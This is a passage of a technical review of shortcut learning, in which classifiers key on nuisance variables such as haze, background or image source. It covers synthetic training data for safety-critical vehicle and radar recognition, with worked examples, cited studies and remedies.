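# Shortcut learning from nuisance variables in synthetic training data for safety-critical classifiers

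## What are shortcuts and nuisance variables, and why do classifiers rely on them?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or radar returns, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their sorting rule from labelled examples, and that rule may not be the one the developers intended. In one such failure, called shortcut learning, the network classifies inputs by something that happened to accompany the class in the examples, rather than by the object itself.

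The best-known illustration is a story in which an army trains a neural network to tell photographs of woods with tanks in them from photographs of the same woods without tanks. The network classifies every photograph correctly, even those not used in training, but then fails on a fresh set. Eventually somebody notices that the tank photographs were all taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

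The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of it going back to 1992, finds no primary source. The versions differ on the decade, the army, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud, and whether the network relied on brightness, shadows or film development. The most likely source is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, some fifty years earlier, he had suggested after a talk on tank recognition that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, which nobody seems to have checked. He was probably commenting on work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, which included a preprocessing step that removes absolute brightness, so it is doubtful that their system could have failed in this way.

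The essay also argues that the legend exaggerates a real problem. Developers now routinely normalise brightness, randomly distort training images and start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs, which makes a classifier less likely to learn a crude brightness rule. The essay's evidence includes a 2011 test by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier trained on one photograph collection dropped from 57% to 36% when tested on another, which is a serious loss but not a collapse. These points are fair for photographs taken by many people with many cameras. They apply less well to images generated by a single program, because one setting in that program can affect every image of a class.

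### Terms

The label, written Y, is the class the classifier should output, such as "truck". A nuisance variable, written Z, is anything that changes the input but should not decide the label, such as haze, the background or the viewing angle. A shortcut is a rule that uses a nuisance variable to predict the label. It works well on the training data but fails when the link between the nuisance variable and the label changes. A generator is the program that makes synthetic data, whether a renderer, a physical simulator, a cut-and-paste script or a text-to-image model. A generator parameter is a setting the generator draws for each sample, such as sun height or camera distance. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier trained on and the data it receives in use.

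A classifier is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Examples include a classifier that recognises trucks for an emergency braking system and one that helps a crew decide what to fire at. Average accuracy is a poor way to judge these classifiers, because it can be high even when a classifier fails nearly every time on one combination of object and conditions.

Most later work on shortcuts builds on *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new data from the same distribution, and fewer still keep working after a distribution shift. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same distribution but fails after the shift.

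Their demonstration uses synthetic images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could separate the training images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers moved the shapes around. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut, so the rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as on the data. They also describe a network trained to detect pneumonia in real chest X-rays, which had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonable predictions, but it did badly on scans from hospitals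 it had not seen.

In both cases, if a developer randomly splits one data set into training and test sets, the test set contains the same link between the nuisance variable and the label, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut still scores well.

### Trucks in haze

An invented example shows how strongly ordinary statistics can push a classifier toward a shortcut. Suppose trucks and cars are equally common. A shape cue indicates the correct class 90% of the time, and haze appears in 95% of truck images and 5% of car images. Within each class, haze and the shape cue are independent.

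Under these assumptions the evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of "truck" against "car" are

ln [P(truck | shape, haze) / P(car | shape, haze)] = ± ln(0.90/0.10) ± ln(0.95/0.05) = ± 2.2 ± 2.9

with a plus wherever a cue points to "truck" and a minus wherever it points to "car". Shape contributes ln 9 = 2.2 and haze ln 19 = 2.9. When an image shows a truck shape in clear air, the sum is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the best guess is "car", with odds of 19 to 9. Haze wins every such conflict. Since the two cues agree in all the remaining images, the best possible classifier for this training data gives exactly the same answers as one that looks at haze and nothing else. Shape affects only how confident it is.

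| Share of trucks / cars in haze | Accuracy, best classifier for the training data | Accuracy, shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% (training) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% / 50% (haze unrelated to class) | 50% | 90% |
| 5% / 95% (link reversed) | 5% | 90% |

Standard training minimises average error on the training set and makes no correction for nuisance variables, so it would be working correctly if it selected 95% accuracy over 90%. Relying on haze raises accuracy by five points in training, but lowers it by forty if haze turns out to be unrelated to the class, and by eighty-five if the link reverses.

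The developer can also see the damage in the training data by checking accuracy on each group. A group is all the samples that share one label and one value of the nuisance variable, such as trucks in haze. The haze rule is right on every truck in haze and every car in clear air, but wrong on every truck in clear air and every car in haze. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any group, is therefore zero, while the shape rule scores 90% in all four groups.

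In trained networks, a nuisance variable can be dangerous even when it is less reliable than the object itself, although the arithmetic above suggests otherwise. If haze appeared in 80% of truck images and 20% of car images, it would contribute only ln 4 = 1.4. The best classifier would follow shape whenever shape and haze conflicted, and it would score 90% everywhere. If haze were equally common in both classes, it would contribute ln 1 = 0, which is the idea behind matching the distributions.

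### Cues that predict and cues that are easy to extract

In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images, each made by joining a real image of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label without error. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that all of these networks relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the vehicle for the other kind did not change their predictions, and larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not help. Since the digit and the vehicle were equally informative, a difference in information cannot explain why the networks relied on the digit.

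In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) define and measure a cue's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They distinguish this from the cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the class. To vary one without the other, they built synthetic data from two numbers per sample, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on a positive value for one class and a negative value for the other. The sign of the core number gives the right class 90% of the time, and the experimenters set the shortcut's rate to the same level or lower. They multiply each number by an amplification factor and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then give the network the sum. Increasing the shortcut's amplification makes it more available without making it more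 predictive.

After training, Hermann and colleagues fed each network 900 probes covering the combinations of the two numbers on an even grid. They scored how closely its decisions followed the sign of the shortcut number, minus how closely they followed the sign of the core number. A score of +1 means the network uses only the shortcut, −1 only the core cue. Because the two cues are correlated, some reliance on the shortcut is statistically justified, so they subtract the score of the optimal classifier for the same data:

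shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The haze rule above would have no shortcut bias on this measure, because it makes the same decisions as the optimal classifier. The measure counts only how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the optimal classifier does.

When both cues were 90% reliable, networks favoured the amplified one, and with enough amplification they favoured a shortcut that was less reliable than the core cue. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Linear models showed little, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it. The effect also appeared in synthetic pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, favoured whichever shape covered more pixels. When the shortcut shape had four times the amplification setting of the other, the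 network favoured it even if it was the less reliable of the two. The same bias could favour backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object does.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a very wide network with one hidden layer. If a is the amplification of a cue and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero, which grows with predictivity, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, against 1.28 for a core cue that is right 90% of the time, so the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core cue. The derivation rests on several approximations, and in it the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so it predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

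A more realistic test used Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto photographed land or water backgrounds, in which the bird correctly predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy again.

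A more recent experiment tested a link similar to the weak haze link that looked harmless above. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid synthetic textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object. The object always determined the label, and the texture matched it in a set proportion of the training images. When that proportion was 75%, networks tested on images in which object and texture disagreed chose the texture's class 74.7% of the time and the object's class 8.8% of the time. An optimal classifier would have ignored the texture. The networks were poor at recognising the objects, with only 30.5% accuracy on such images even when the texture carried no information. But a feature with low availability is one that is hard to recognise, and a distant vehicle in a cluttered scene may be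 no easier.

### Why training favours large margins

A classifier can keep some weight on a cue that is sometimes wrong, even when another cue is always right and could bring the training error to zero on its own. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) traced this to the loss function that nearly everyone uses.

The margin of a sample is the classifier's score multiplied by the true label, with the classes coded as +1 and −1. A positive margin means the classifier is right, and a larger positive margin means it is more confident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing margins long after every answer is right. Earlier theory had established that, for a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate, the direction of the weights converges to that of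 the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training sample a margin of at least 1.

A preference for small weights favours cues with large values. In the synthetic example of Puli and colleagues, one coordinate of the input always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, equals ten times the label in 90% of samples and minus ten times the label in the rest. The remaining 298 coordinates are random noise. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the perfect cue but only 0.1 on the shortcut, so the squared weights are 1 and 0.01. The shortcut alone misclassifies a tenth of the samples, but the model can memorise these exceptions because each sample's noise values are distinctive. Weights aligned with the noise of the exceptions raise the margins of those samples in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, d, and disturb the other samples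 only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues proved that when the exceptions are few enough, d is large enough and the shortcut is strong enough, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than any solution that relies mainly on the perfect cue. They also showed that this can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training samples.

In their experiment, a linear model trained on 1,000 samples reached 100% training accuracy but stayed below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only a tenth of the time. The model correctly classified about 90% of the test samples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the rest. In the truck example, the network relies on haze and memorizes the few trucks in clear air individually from incidental pixels. The training error is zero, so a developer watching the training curve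 would see nothing wrong.

This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models show almost no shortcut bias. Different set-ups probably explain the discrepancy. Hermann and colleagues trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy, and their inputs held two cues but no separate noise that the models could have used to memorise exceptions.

Puli and colleagues went on to prove that a linear classifier with the same margin on every training sample must, in their example, use the perfect cue alone, and they designed losses that push towards equal margins. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, doubt that margins are the whole explanation. They model training data as clusters, for instance a large one of trucks in haze and a small one of trucks in clear air. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight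 that a linear network trained on squared error gives to a cluster is, apart from its sign,

π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ its centre and σ² the average spread of samples around their centres. With no spread, π cancels and the size of the cluster is irrelevant. With realistic spread, larger clusters weigh more, and their analysis has this lasting when a penalty keeps the margins in check. Their experiments with ResNet-18 used doctored image sets in nearly the proportions of the haze example; in one, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. If they are right, changing the loss function removes one cause and leaves another, which lies in the composition of the data.

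### The order in which networks learn cues

The same analysis explains why a network learns some patterns faster than others. During training, the network's remaining error splits into components, each corresponding to a pattern in the data. Each component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. Lim and colleagues showed that patterns shared by most of the data have large λ, so the network fits them first.

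*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also analyses an idealised network and finds that it learns the spurious cue first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core cues and α is the share of samples in which the spurious cue agrees with the label. In the haze example, where α is 95%, haze would need to be only just over 1.11 times as strong as shape to be learned first.

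In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give reasons to think that a network that learns a shortcut first may not catch up on the real rule later. In their mathematical model, the true label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone, while a third input agrees with the label most of the time. The weight on the third input grows exponentially fast. Once it has given most samples a large margin, those samples contribute little to further updates, and the real rule stays suppressed. With an amount of data that would be enough to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% on samples that follow the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the input grows. When that share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar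 have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

Networks may also learn haze sooner than they learn the outline of a truck. The review of training dynamics in *Position* (2026) cites a 2023 result that networks first learn how the classes differ on average, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complex patterns. Haze that lightens a whole image changes the average much more than a truck's outline does, because the outline can appear anywhere in the frame and at any angle. The same review notes that networks may instead favour patterns that occur often, with simple ones just happening to be common. Either tendency would favour haze that appears in 95% of truck images.

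*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest joint description of a rule and of the labels it leaves uncertain. A more complicated rule shortens the total only when there are enough samples for the shorter description of the labels to outweigh the rule's extra length. On this view, more data can move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex feature. In the haze example, though, haze alone leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each label, shape alone leaves 0.47, and the two together leave 0.17. More images from the same generator would therefore justify adding shape to haze, but never dropping haze.

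### Architecture and training settings

Developers might hope to avoid shortcuts by choosing a better network. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues described standard image networks as relying on texture and largely ignoring global shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) revised this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed one kind of cue at a time in measured images, instead of setting cues against each other, and found that convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape. Modern training methods and architectures reduced that dependence. Remote sensing models relied more on texture than ordinary vision models did, which is of some concern for classifying vehicles in overhead images.

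Comparisons of architectures on planted shortcuts have produced conflicting results. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added artificial marks to four standard image sets. Vision transformers, which process an image as a collection of patches, relied on the marks most and convolutional networks least. Park and colleagues found the reverse in one of their digit tasks. After training on images in which texture always matched the digit, a small convolutional network correctly classified 3.2% of images in which the two conflicted, while a small patch-based network correctly classified 48.0%. The two studies used different networks, cues and tasks, and neither result supports choosing an architecture for its resistance to shortcuts.

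The evidence on learning rates is also mixed. Suhail and colleagues found that higher rates reinforced shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports the opposite from experiments with artificially coloured digits. It proposes that large updates, probably triggered by errors on samples that contradict the shortcut, reset the neurons that had come to depend on it. This mechanism needs such samples, so it would have little effect if a planted mark matched the label in every sample. The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates, also matters. In a synthetic test with a simple cue that had a correlation strength of 0.9 and a complex one that was always right, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple cue, while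 those trained with the popular optimiser Adam made more use of the complex one.

Pretraining has the most consistent support, but its benefit is limited. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports worse shortcut learning in networks trained from scratch than in pretrained ones, and Hermann and colleagues saw a benefit from pretraining on Waterbirds. However, when Park and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of fixed, mostly pretrained networks, accuracy on conflicting images was 44.9% when texture matched the label 75% of the time and 11.4% when it always matched. Networks first trained with uninformative textures also learned the shortcut when it appeared in later training data. Their accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after a single pass through data in which texture strongly predicted the label.

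## How does synthetic data come to tie a nuisance variable to the label?

In measured data, links between nuisance variables and labels come from where and when people collected the samples. In synthetic data, they come from settings a developer chose, the way the program processes each object, or the photographs used to train a text-to-image model. Researchers have run experiments on text-to-image models and on mixtures of real and synthetic images, but the renderer and radar examples that come first are invented and based only on how such programs work.

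### Settings chosen class by class

A scene script often has a separate block of settings for each class. Suppose a developer places the camera 60 to 200 metres from each truck, so that the whole vehicle fits into the frame, and 20 to 120 metres from each car. Both ranges are sensible, but together they make every vehicle beyond 120 metres a truck and every vehicle closer than 60 metres a car. Between 60 and 120 metres, "car" is the better guess because cars are spread over a narrower range and so are more common at any given distance. A classifier that guesses "truck" beyond 120 metres and "car" otherwise is right on all the cars and 57% of the trucks, or 79% overall, without using the vehicle's shape. The network can estimate the distance from the image, using the sharpness of the road surface or the amount of haze.

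The classes can end up with different values of a nuisance variable by accident. For example, one developer may write the truck scenes in March, and another may write the car scenes in June, after a colleague has changed the default sun height.

### Object models, renderers and noise models

The components of a generator can also tie a nuisance variable to the label. If the truck models come from one supplier and the car models from another, the two classes may differ in surface detail or in how the paint reflects light. A network could then separate them by rendering style.

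A radar simulator can tie the noise level to the label. Suppose trucks reflect ten times as much power as cars, and the script adds noise at a fixed ratio to the strongest return in each image. The noise in truck images is then ten times as strong as in car images in every pixel, including those that show only ground, so a classifier could recognise a truck image from the ground pixels alone.

In the extreme case, one class consists of real photographs and the others consist of generated images. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, tried this with ten classes of small images, including cars and trucks. They first trained networks on images from Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Then they replaced the synthetic images of frogs, the class on which these networks did worst, with real photographs and trained again. All the test images were real.

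With ResNet-50, recall for frogs (the share of frogs the network recognised) rose by 0.92, while precision (the share of "frog" answers that were right) fell by 0.52. Recall fell in all nine other classes, by 0.17 for cars and 0.10 for trucks, and two other architectures showed the same pattern. Paxton and colleagues attribute this to a disturbed balance in learning. A shortcut would be a more specific explanation. Because every real photograph in the training data showed a frog, the networks could have learned to treat looking like a real photograph as evidence for "frog". Paxton and colleagues did not test this, but it fits another of their results. When they mixed real photographs evenly into all ten classes, so that the source no longer indicated the class, the networks did about as well as those trained on real photographs alone once real photographs made up 30 to 40% of the data.

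### Automatic scaling

A link can also arise after the generator has drawn its parameters, because many pipelines rescale each image according to what is in it. In the radar simulator, the effect of dividing each image by its strongest return depends on how another part of the program sets the noise. The division would remove the noise cue just described, since that noise was proportional to the strongest return. But if the noise has the same strength in every image, which is more realistic, the division creates a shortcut by making both the noise and the clutter around a truck ten times weaker than around a car.

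Cropping has a similar effect on camera images. If a script scales every vehicle to fill a frame 224 pixels wide, one pixel covers 5.4 centimetres beside a 12-metre truck and 1.8 centimetres beside a 4-metre car, so gravel and lane markings look three times finer next to the truck. This difference can appear even if the developer draws the road, sun height and camera distance from the same distributions for both classes.

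Some of these effects also occur in real sensors. A large white truck makes an automatic camera reduce its exposure, which darkens the background, so a renderer that reproduces this effect is accurate. A classifier that relies on the darker background may keep working in deployment until the camera is replaced with one that has different exposure control.

### Combinations that never get generated

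Many scripts place objects at random and discard any scene in which two overlap. Long vehicles overlap with other objects more often, especially in tight spaces. Suppose half of the attempts for each class are in narrow streets and half on wide roads, and that the script discards 80% of the trucks and 20% of the cars in narrow streets but none on wide roads. Of the surviving trucks, 17% are in narrow streets, compared with 44% of the surviving cars. If the developer then generates more scenes until both classes are the same size, 73% of the vehicles in narrow streets are cars, even though the placement settings were the same for both classes.

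If the script discards every truck in a narrow street, no training image contradicts the rule that vehicles in narrow streets are cars. The problem is also harder to detect, because a test set from the same generator has no trucks in narrow streets either. Worst-group accuracy is then the minimum over only the groups that exist in the test set, so it may look fine even if the classifier mislabels trucks in narrow streets.

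### Text-to-image models and the usual setting of an object

A developer who uses a text-to-image model may provide only a prompt. "A photo of a truck" does not specify the road, the weather or the camera position, so the model fills them in according to what usually accompanied the word "truck" in its training data. If trucks usually appeared on highways and cars in towns, the generated images of the two classes will differ in the same way.

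*DOS* (2025) indirectly measures such links in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, part of which is believed to have been used to train text-to-image models. Of the captions that mention a crab or an octopus, 0.914% mention both. For giraffes and dolphins, which have very different usual backgrounds, the figure is 0.029%, about a thirtieth as high. This makes it plausible that a generator's training data rarely showed an animal away from its usual setting. But these figures count words in captions, not backgrounds in images, and they don't measure how strongly trucks are linked to highways.

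Prompting for an unusual setting may not break the link between a nuisance variable and the label. *ContextBias* (2026) used four text-to-image models to generate 66,240 images of people in 92 roles, many of them in settings unrelated to the role. The clothing and tools typical of a role mostly remained, and often became more uniform in the unrelated settings. Scene composition and camera framing changed more with the prompt. The study did not examine vehicles, but if the same pattern holds for them, a prompt could move a truck into a town more easily than it could remove the smaller things that usually appear with a truck.

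Adapting the generator to a developer's own photographs may strengthen the link between the nuisance variable and the label if the photographs are biased. Diffusion models, the usual kind of text-to-image model, tend to learn the biases in their training set. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses this tendency to deliberately generate images that follow the bias, then trains a network on them to recognise it. A developer who trains a generator on biased photographs for any other purpose gets the same kind of images unintentionally.

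In *REAL-FAKE*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noted that text prompts leave out exposure, saturation and which objects occur in which scenes. They therefore also gave the generator the average image features of each class, taken from real photographs. This brings synthetic images closer to real ones, and a ResNet-50 trained only on their synthetic images reached 70.9% on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. But if real trucks are mostly on highways, the average features of "truck" include the highway, so making synthetic images resemble real ones conflicts with keeping nuisance variables such as background similar across classes.

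Newer generators have not obviously helped. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training sets for 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompt was only the class name, accuracy on real photographs declined as the generators became newer, although the images looked better and followed the prompts more closely. Many of the newer models produced images concentrated in a small part of the range that real photographs cover. They did not measure whether backgrounds had become tied to classes, but a generator that draws each class in only a few ways gives a network more chances to find a background that appears with only one class. Prompting with detailed captions widened the range, but the captions described real photographs, so they would have carried over any link they described between background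 and class.

Synthetic data does not inherently produce more shortcuts than measured data; the outcome depends on what the generator does for each class. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) tested networks on real photographs in which the object had been cut out and placed on a new background, either from its own class or from another. The drop in accuracy from the first kind to the second measures reliance on the background. Networks trained on synthetic images did about as well as a strong network trained on real ones, and all were quite robust. In *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020), a traffic-sign classifier trained only on synthetic images relied more on the sign itself than one trained on real photographs did, judging by maps of which pixels influenced the output. Such maps are weak evidence, but the result is to be expected when a developer builds the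 generator specifically to vary the surroundings.

### Adding synthetic images to repair a biased real set

Developers often use synthetic images to break a link they have found between a nuisance variable and the label in measured data, but this can create another link. Suppose a real training set has 950 trucks and 50 cars on highways, and 50 trucks and 950 cars in towns. Adding 900 synthetic trucks in towns and 900 synthetic cars on highways gives 950 images in each of the four groups, so the scene no longer predicts the class across the whole set. But every synthetic town image shows a truck and every synthetic highway image shows a car, so the scene still predicts the class within the synthetic images.

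| Scene and source | Trucks | Cars | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, real | 950 | 50 | truck | 950 |
| Town, real | 50 | 950 | car | 950 |
| Town, synthetic | 900 | 0 | truck | 900 |
| Highway, synthetic | 0 | 900 | car | 900 |

A rule that uses only the scene and the source is right on 3,700 of 3,800 images, or 97.4%. Its 100 errors are the real trucks in towns and the real cars on highways, the groups the developer wanted to help. In use, every input comes from a real camera, so the rule becomes "highway means truck" again and the repair has no effect.

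The scene and the source predict the class only in combination, and either one alone gives 50% accuracy. Checking one nuisance variable at a time would therefore miss the problem, so the variables have to be matched jointly. The need to combine them may also offer some protection, since networks tend to learn simple patterns before combinations.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that no choice of added images avoids the problem completely. Let G be the source of an image, real or synthetic. Suppose the real data contain two classes, y and y′, and two values of the nuisance variable, z and z′, such that

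Synthetic data ties a nuisance variable Z to the label Y when examples labeled y take the value z more often than z′, while examples labeled y′ take z′ more often than z. In symbols, P(Z = z | Y = y) > P(Z = z′ | Y = y) and P(Z = z′ | Y = y′) > P(Z = z | Y = y′).

In the example, trucks are more often on highways than in towns, and cars the reverse. Then every data set made by adding synthetic images to the real ones has

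P(Y | Z, G) ≠ P(Y),

so the nuisance variable and the source together still carry information about the class.

This is because the real images keep their bias. For the pair to carry no information, real highway images would have to make up the same share of all trucks as of all cars, and so would real town images. Adding synthetic trucks shrinks both shares for trucks by the same factor, so real highway trucks still outnumber real town trucks by 19 to 1. For cars the ratio stays at 1 to 19, however many synthetic cars the developer adds. Because these ratios differ, the two shares cannot both be the same for trucks and cars.

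The theorem covers only adding images. A developer could instead balance the real images by discarding 900 highway trucks and 900 town cars, but this would leave only 200 of the 2,000. The theorem also doesn't measure how strong the remaining link is. If the developer added the same 1,800 synthetic images evenly, 450 to each group, the scene would still predict the class, but with only 73.7% accuracy. The link matters only if a network can distinguish real from synthetic images. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work showing that diffusion models leave detectable traces in their output.

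### The two-stage remedy

One solution is to train the network first on synthetic images only, with the same number in every group, and then on the real images only. Because each stage contains only one source, the network cannot gain anything by distinguishing synthetic images from real ones.

Qraitem and colleagues compared this with the two ways of mixing described above, filling the gaps and adding a balanced set, using the same number of synthetic images for each. The real photographs came from three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the network had to recognise smiling faces, with gender as the nuisance variable. In UTK-Face, it had to recognise gender, with age as the nuisance variable. In SpuCo Animals, the classes were large dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, each with a usual background. They set the share of images in each class that followed the link between class and nuisance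 variable to 90, 95, 97, 99 or 99.9%, starting at 95% for SpuCo Animals. They generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that named both the class and the nuisance value.

| Use of synthetic images | Worst-group accuracy, SpuCo Animals (ResNet-50) | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA-HQ (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 54.2% |
| Mixed in to fill the gaps | 59.5% | 64.9% |
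| Mixed in as a balanced set | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| First stage only, then real images | 72.6% | 82.8% |

The animal figures are averages over the bias levels. On UTK-Face, the same averages were 36.5% and 40.2% for the two kinds of mixing and 56.2% for the two-stage method. The largest gain over earlier methods in any setting was about 20 points.

Mixing also did much better than doing nothing. A network that relied entirely on scene and source would score zero on its worst group, and these networks scored well above that. Qraitem and colleagues found that networks trained on mixed data represented real and synthetic images in separate clusters, while the two-stage method brought them closer together. That is consistent with a shortcut through the source, but a network can represent the source without using it to classify images. The size of the performance gap between the methods is better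 evidence of a shortcut than the clusters, though it could have other causes too.

The order of the stages matters. With the animals, training on synthetic images alone gave 51.2%, and training on real images first and synthetic ones second gave 59.6%. Balance in the first stage also matters. In CelebA-HQ with ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 82.3% with a balanced first stage, and 69.6% when the synthetic images had the same bias as the real ones. It was 77.6% when the prompts left out gender, probably because Stable Diffusion's own images of smiling and unsmiling people are unbalanced by gender. This is some of the most direct evidence that leaving a nuisance variable out of a prompt can harm a classifier.

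The second stage still uses biased data, so the network may relearn the shortcut, as Park and colleagues' networks did. This happened much less here, and it is not obvious why. One possible reason is that the learning rates listed for some of the two-stage runs are as low as 10⁻⁹, which would barely change the network after the first stage. Qraitem and colleagues chose these rates on a validation set with at least ten samples from every group, so a developer would need a few real examples of trucks in towns to tune the method. They also suggest combining the second stage with training methods that give more weight to rare groups. This combination added about three points on average.

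The method works only as well as the generator follows prompts. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models sometimes fail when a prompt combines things that rarely occur together. Those are the combinations that a biased data set lacks.

### Later approaches

In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) address the case where the developer does not know what the nuisance variable is. They cluster the real images of each class by visual similarity and adapt Stable Diffusion to generate images from any chosen cluster. They then generate extra images, mainly for the rare clusters, mix them with the real data and train a classifier. Finally, they retrain only its last layer, on synthetic images spread evenly over the clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images, and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA, a dataset of photographs.

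The first step mixes sources in the way Qraitem and colleagues warned against. The last step uses only synthetic images, so the classifier can no longer use an image's source to predict its label, which may be part of why the method works. The clusters are only a substitute for real groups, and some may reflect pose or lighting unrelated to the shortcut. Retraining the last layer on real images with known groups still did better on both data sets, at 92.9% and 88.3%.

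Another approach is to edit real images instead of generating new ones. *DDB* (2025) uses a diffusion model to change selected regions to produce the scarce combinations, then uses a classifier's predictions to help remove bad results. The edited images are then concentrated in the rare groups, so traces of editing could become a cue. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) avoids this by repainting the background of every training image four times. For Waterbirds, it uses the same two water prompts and two land prompts on every image. In the truck example, this method would show every truck and every car both on a highway and in a town. If the developer left out the originals and the repainting worked equally well around both kinds of vehicle, neither the scene nor the traces of repainting would indicate the class.

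The amount of real data also affects whether mixing in synthetic data helps. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports adding 40,000 synthetic slices of medical scans, balanced by sex and age, to different numbers of real ones. Adding them to only 500 real slices made the classifier worse. With about 20,000 or more real slices, its average score across the groups was higher than that of a classifier trained only on all 58,499 real slices.

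Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, make use of something that measured data rarely offers: the program that assembled an image can record which pixels belong to the object. During training they add a penalty for sensitivity to the other pixels. For an image with a single label y this is

‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the network's score for y, ∇f(x) is how much that score changes with each pixel, and M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The penalty would discourage a network from using the highway behind a truck or the noise in an empty corner. It would do nothing about a difference in paint or rendering style on the truck itself, because those pixels belong to the object.

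## How much of radar vehicle recognition is the background?

The best-documented shortcut in vehicle recognition comes from measured radar images, not synthetic ones. On the benchmark that radar researchers have used since the 1990s, a network can still identify the vehicle in nearly three quarters of the test images with the vehicle blanked out. The people who collected the images often recorded all the examples of one vehicle type against the same background. A badly configured synthetic data generator can produce the same fault, for example by giving each class its own ground texture.

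### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images the ground from a moving platform, usually an aircraft or a satellite. It sends out microwaves and records how strongly each patch of ground reflects them, so it works at night and through cloud. The images are real measurements, and "synthetic" refers to how the radar combines echoes from many points along its path, as if it had one very long antenna.

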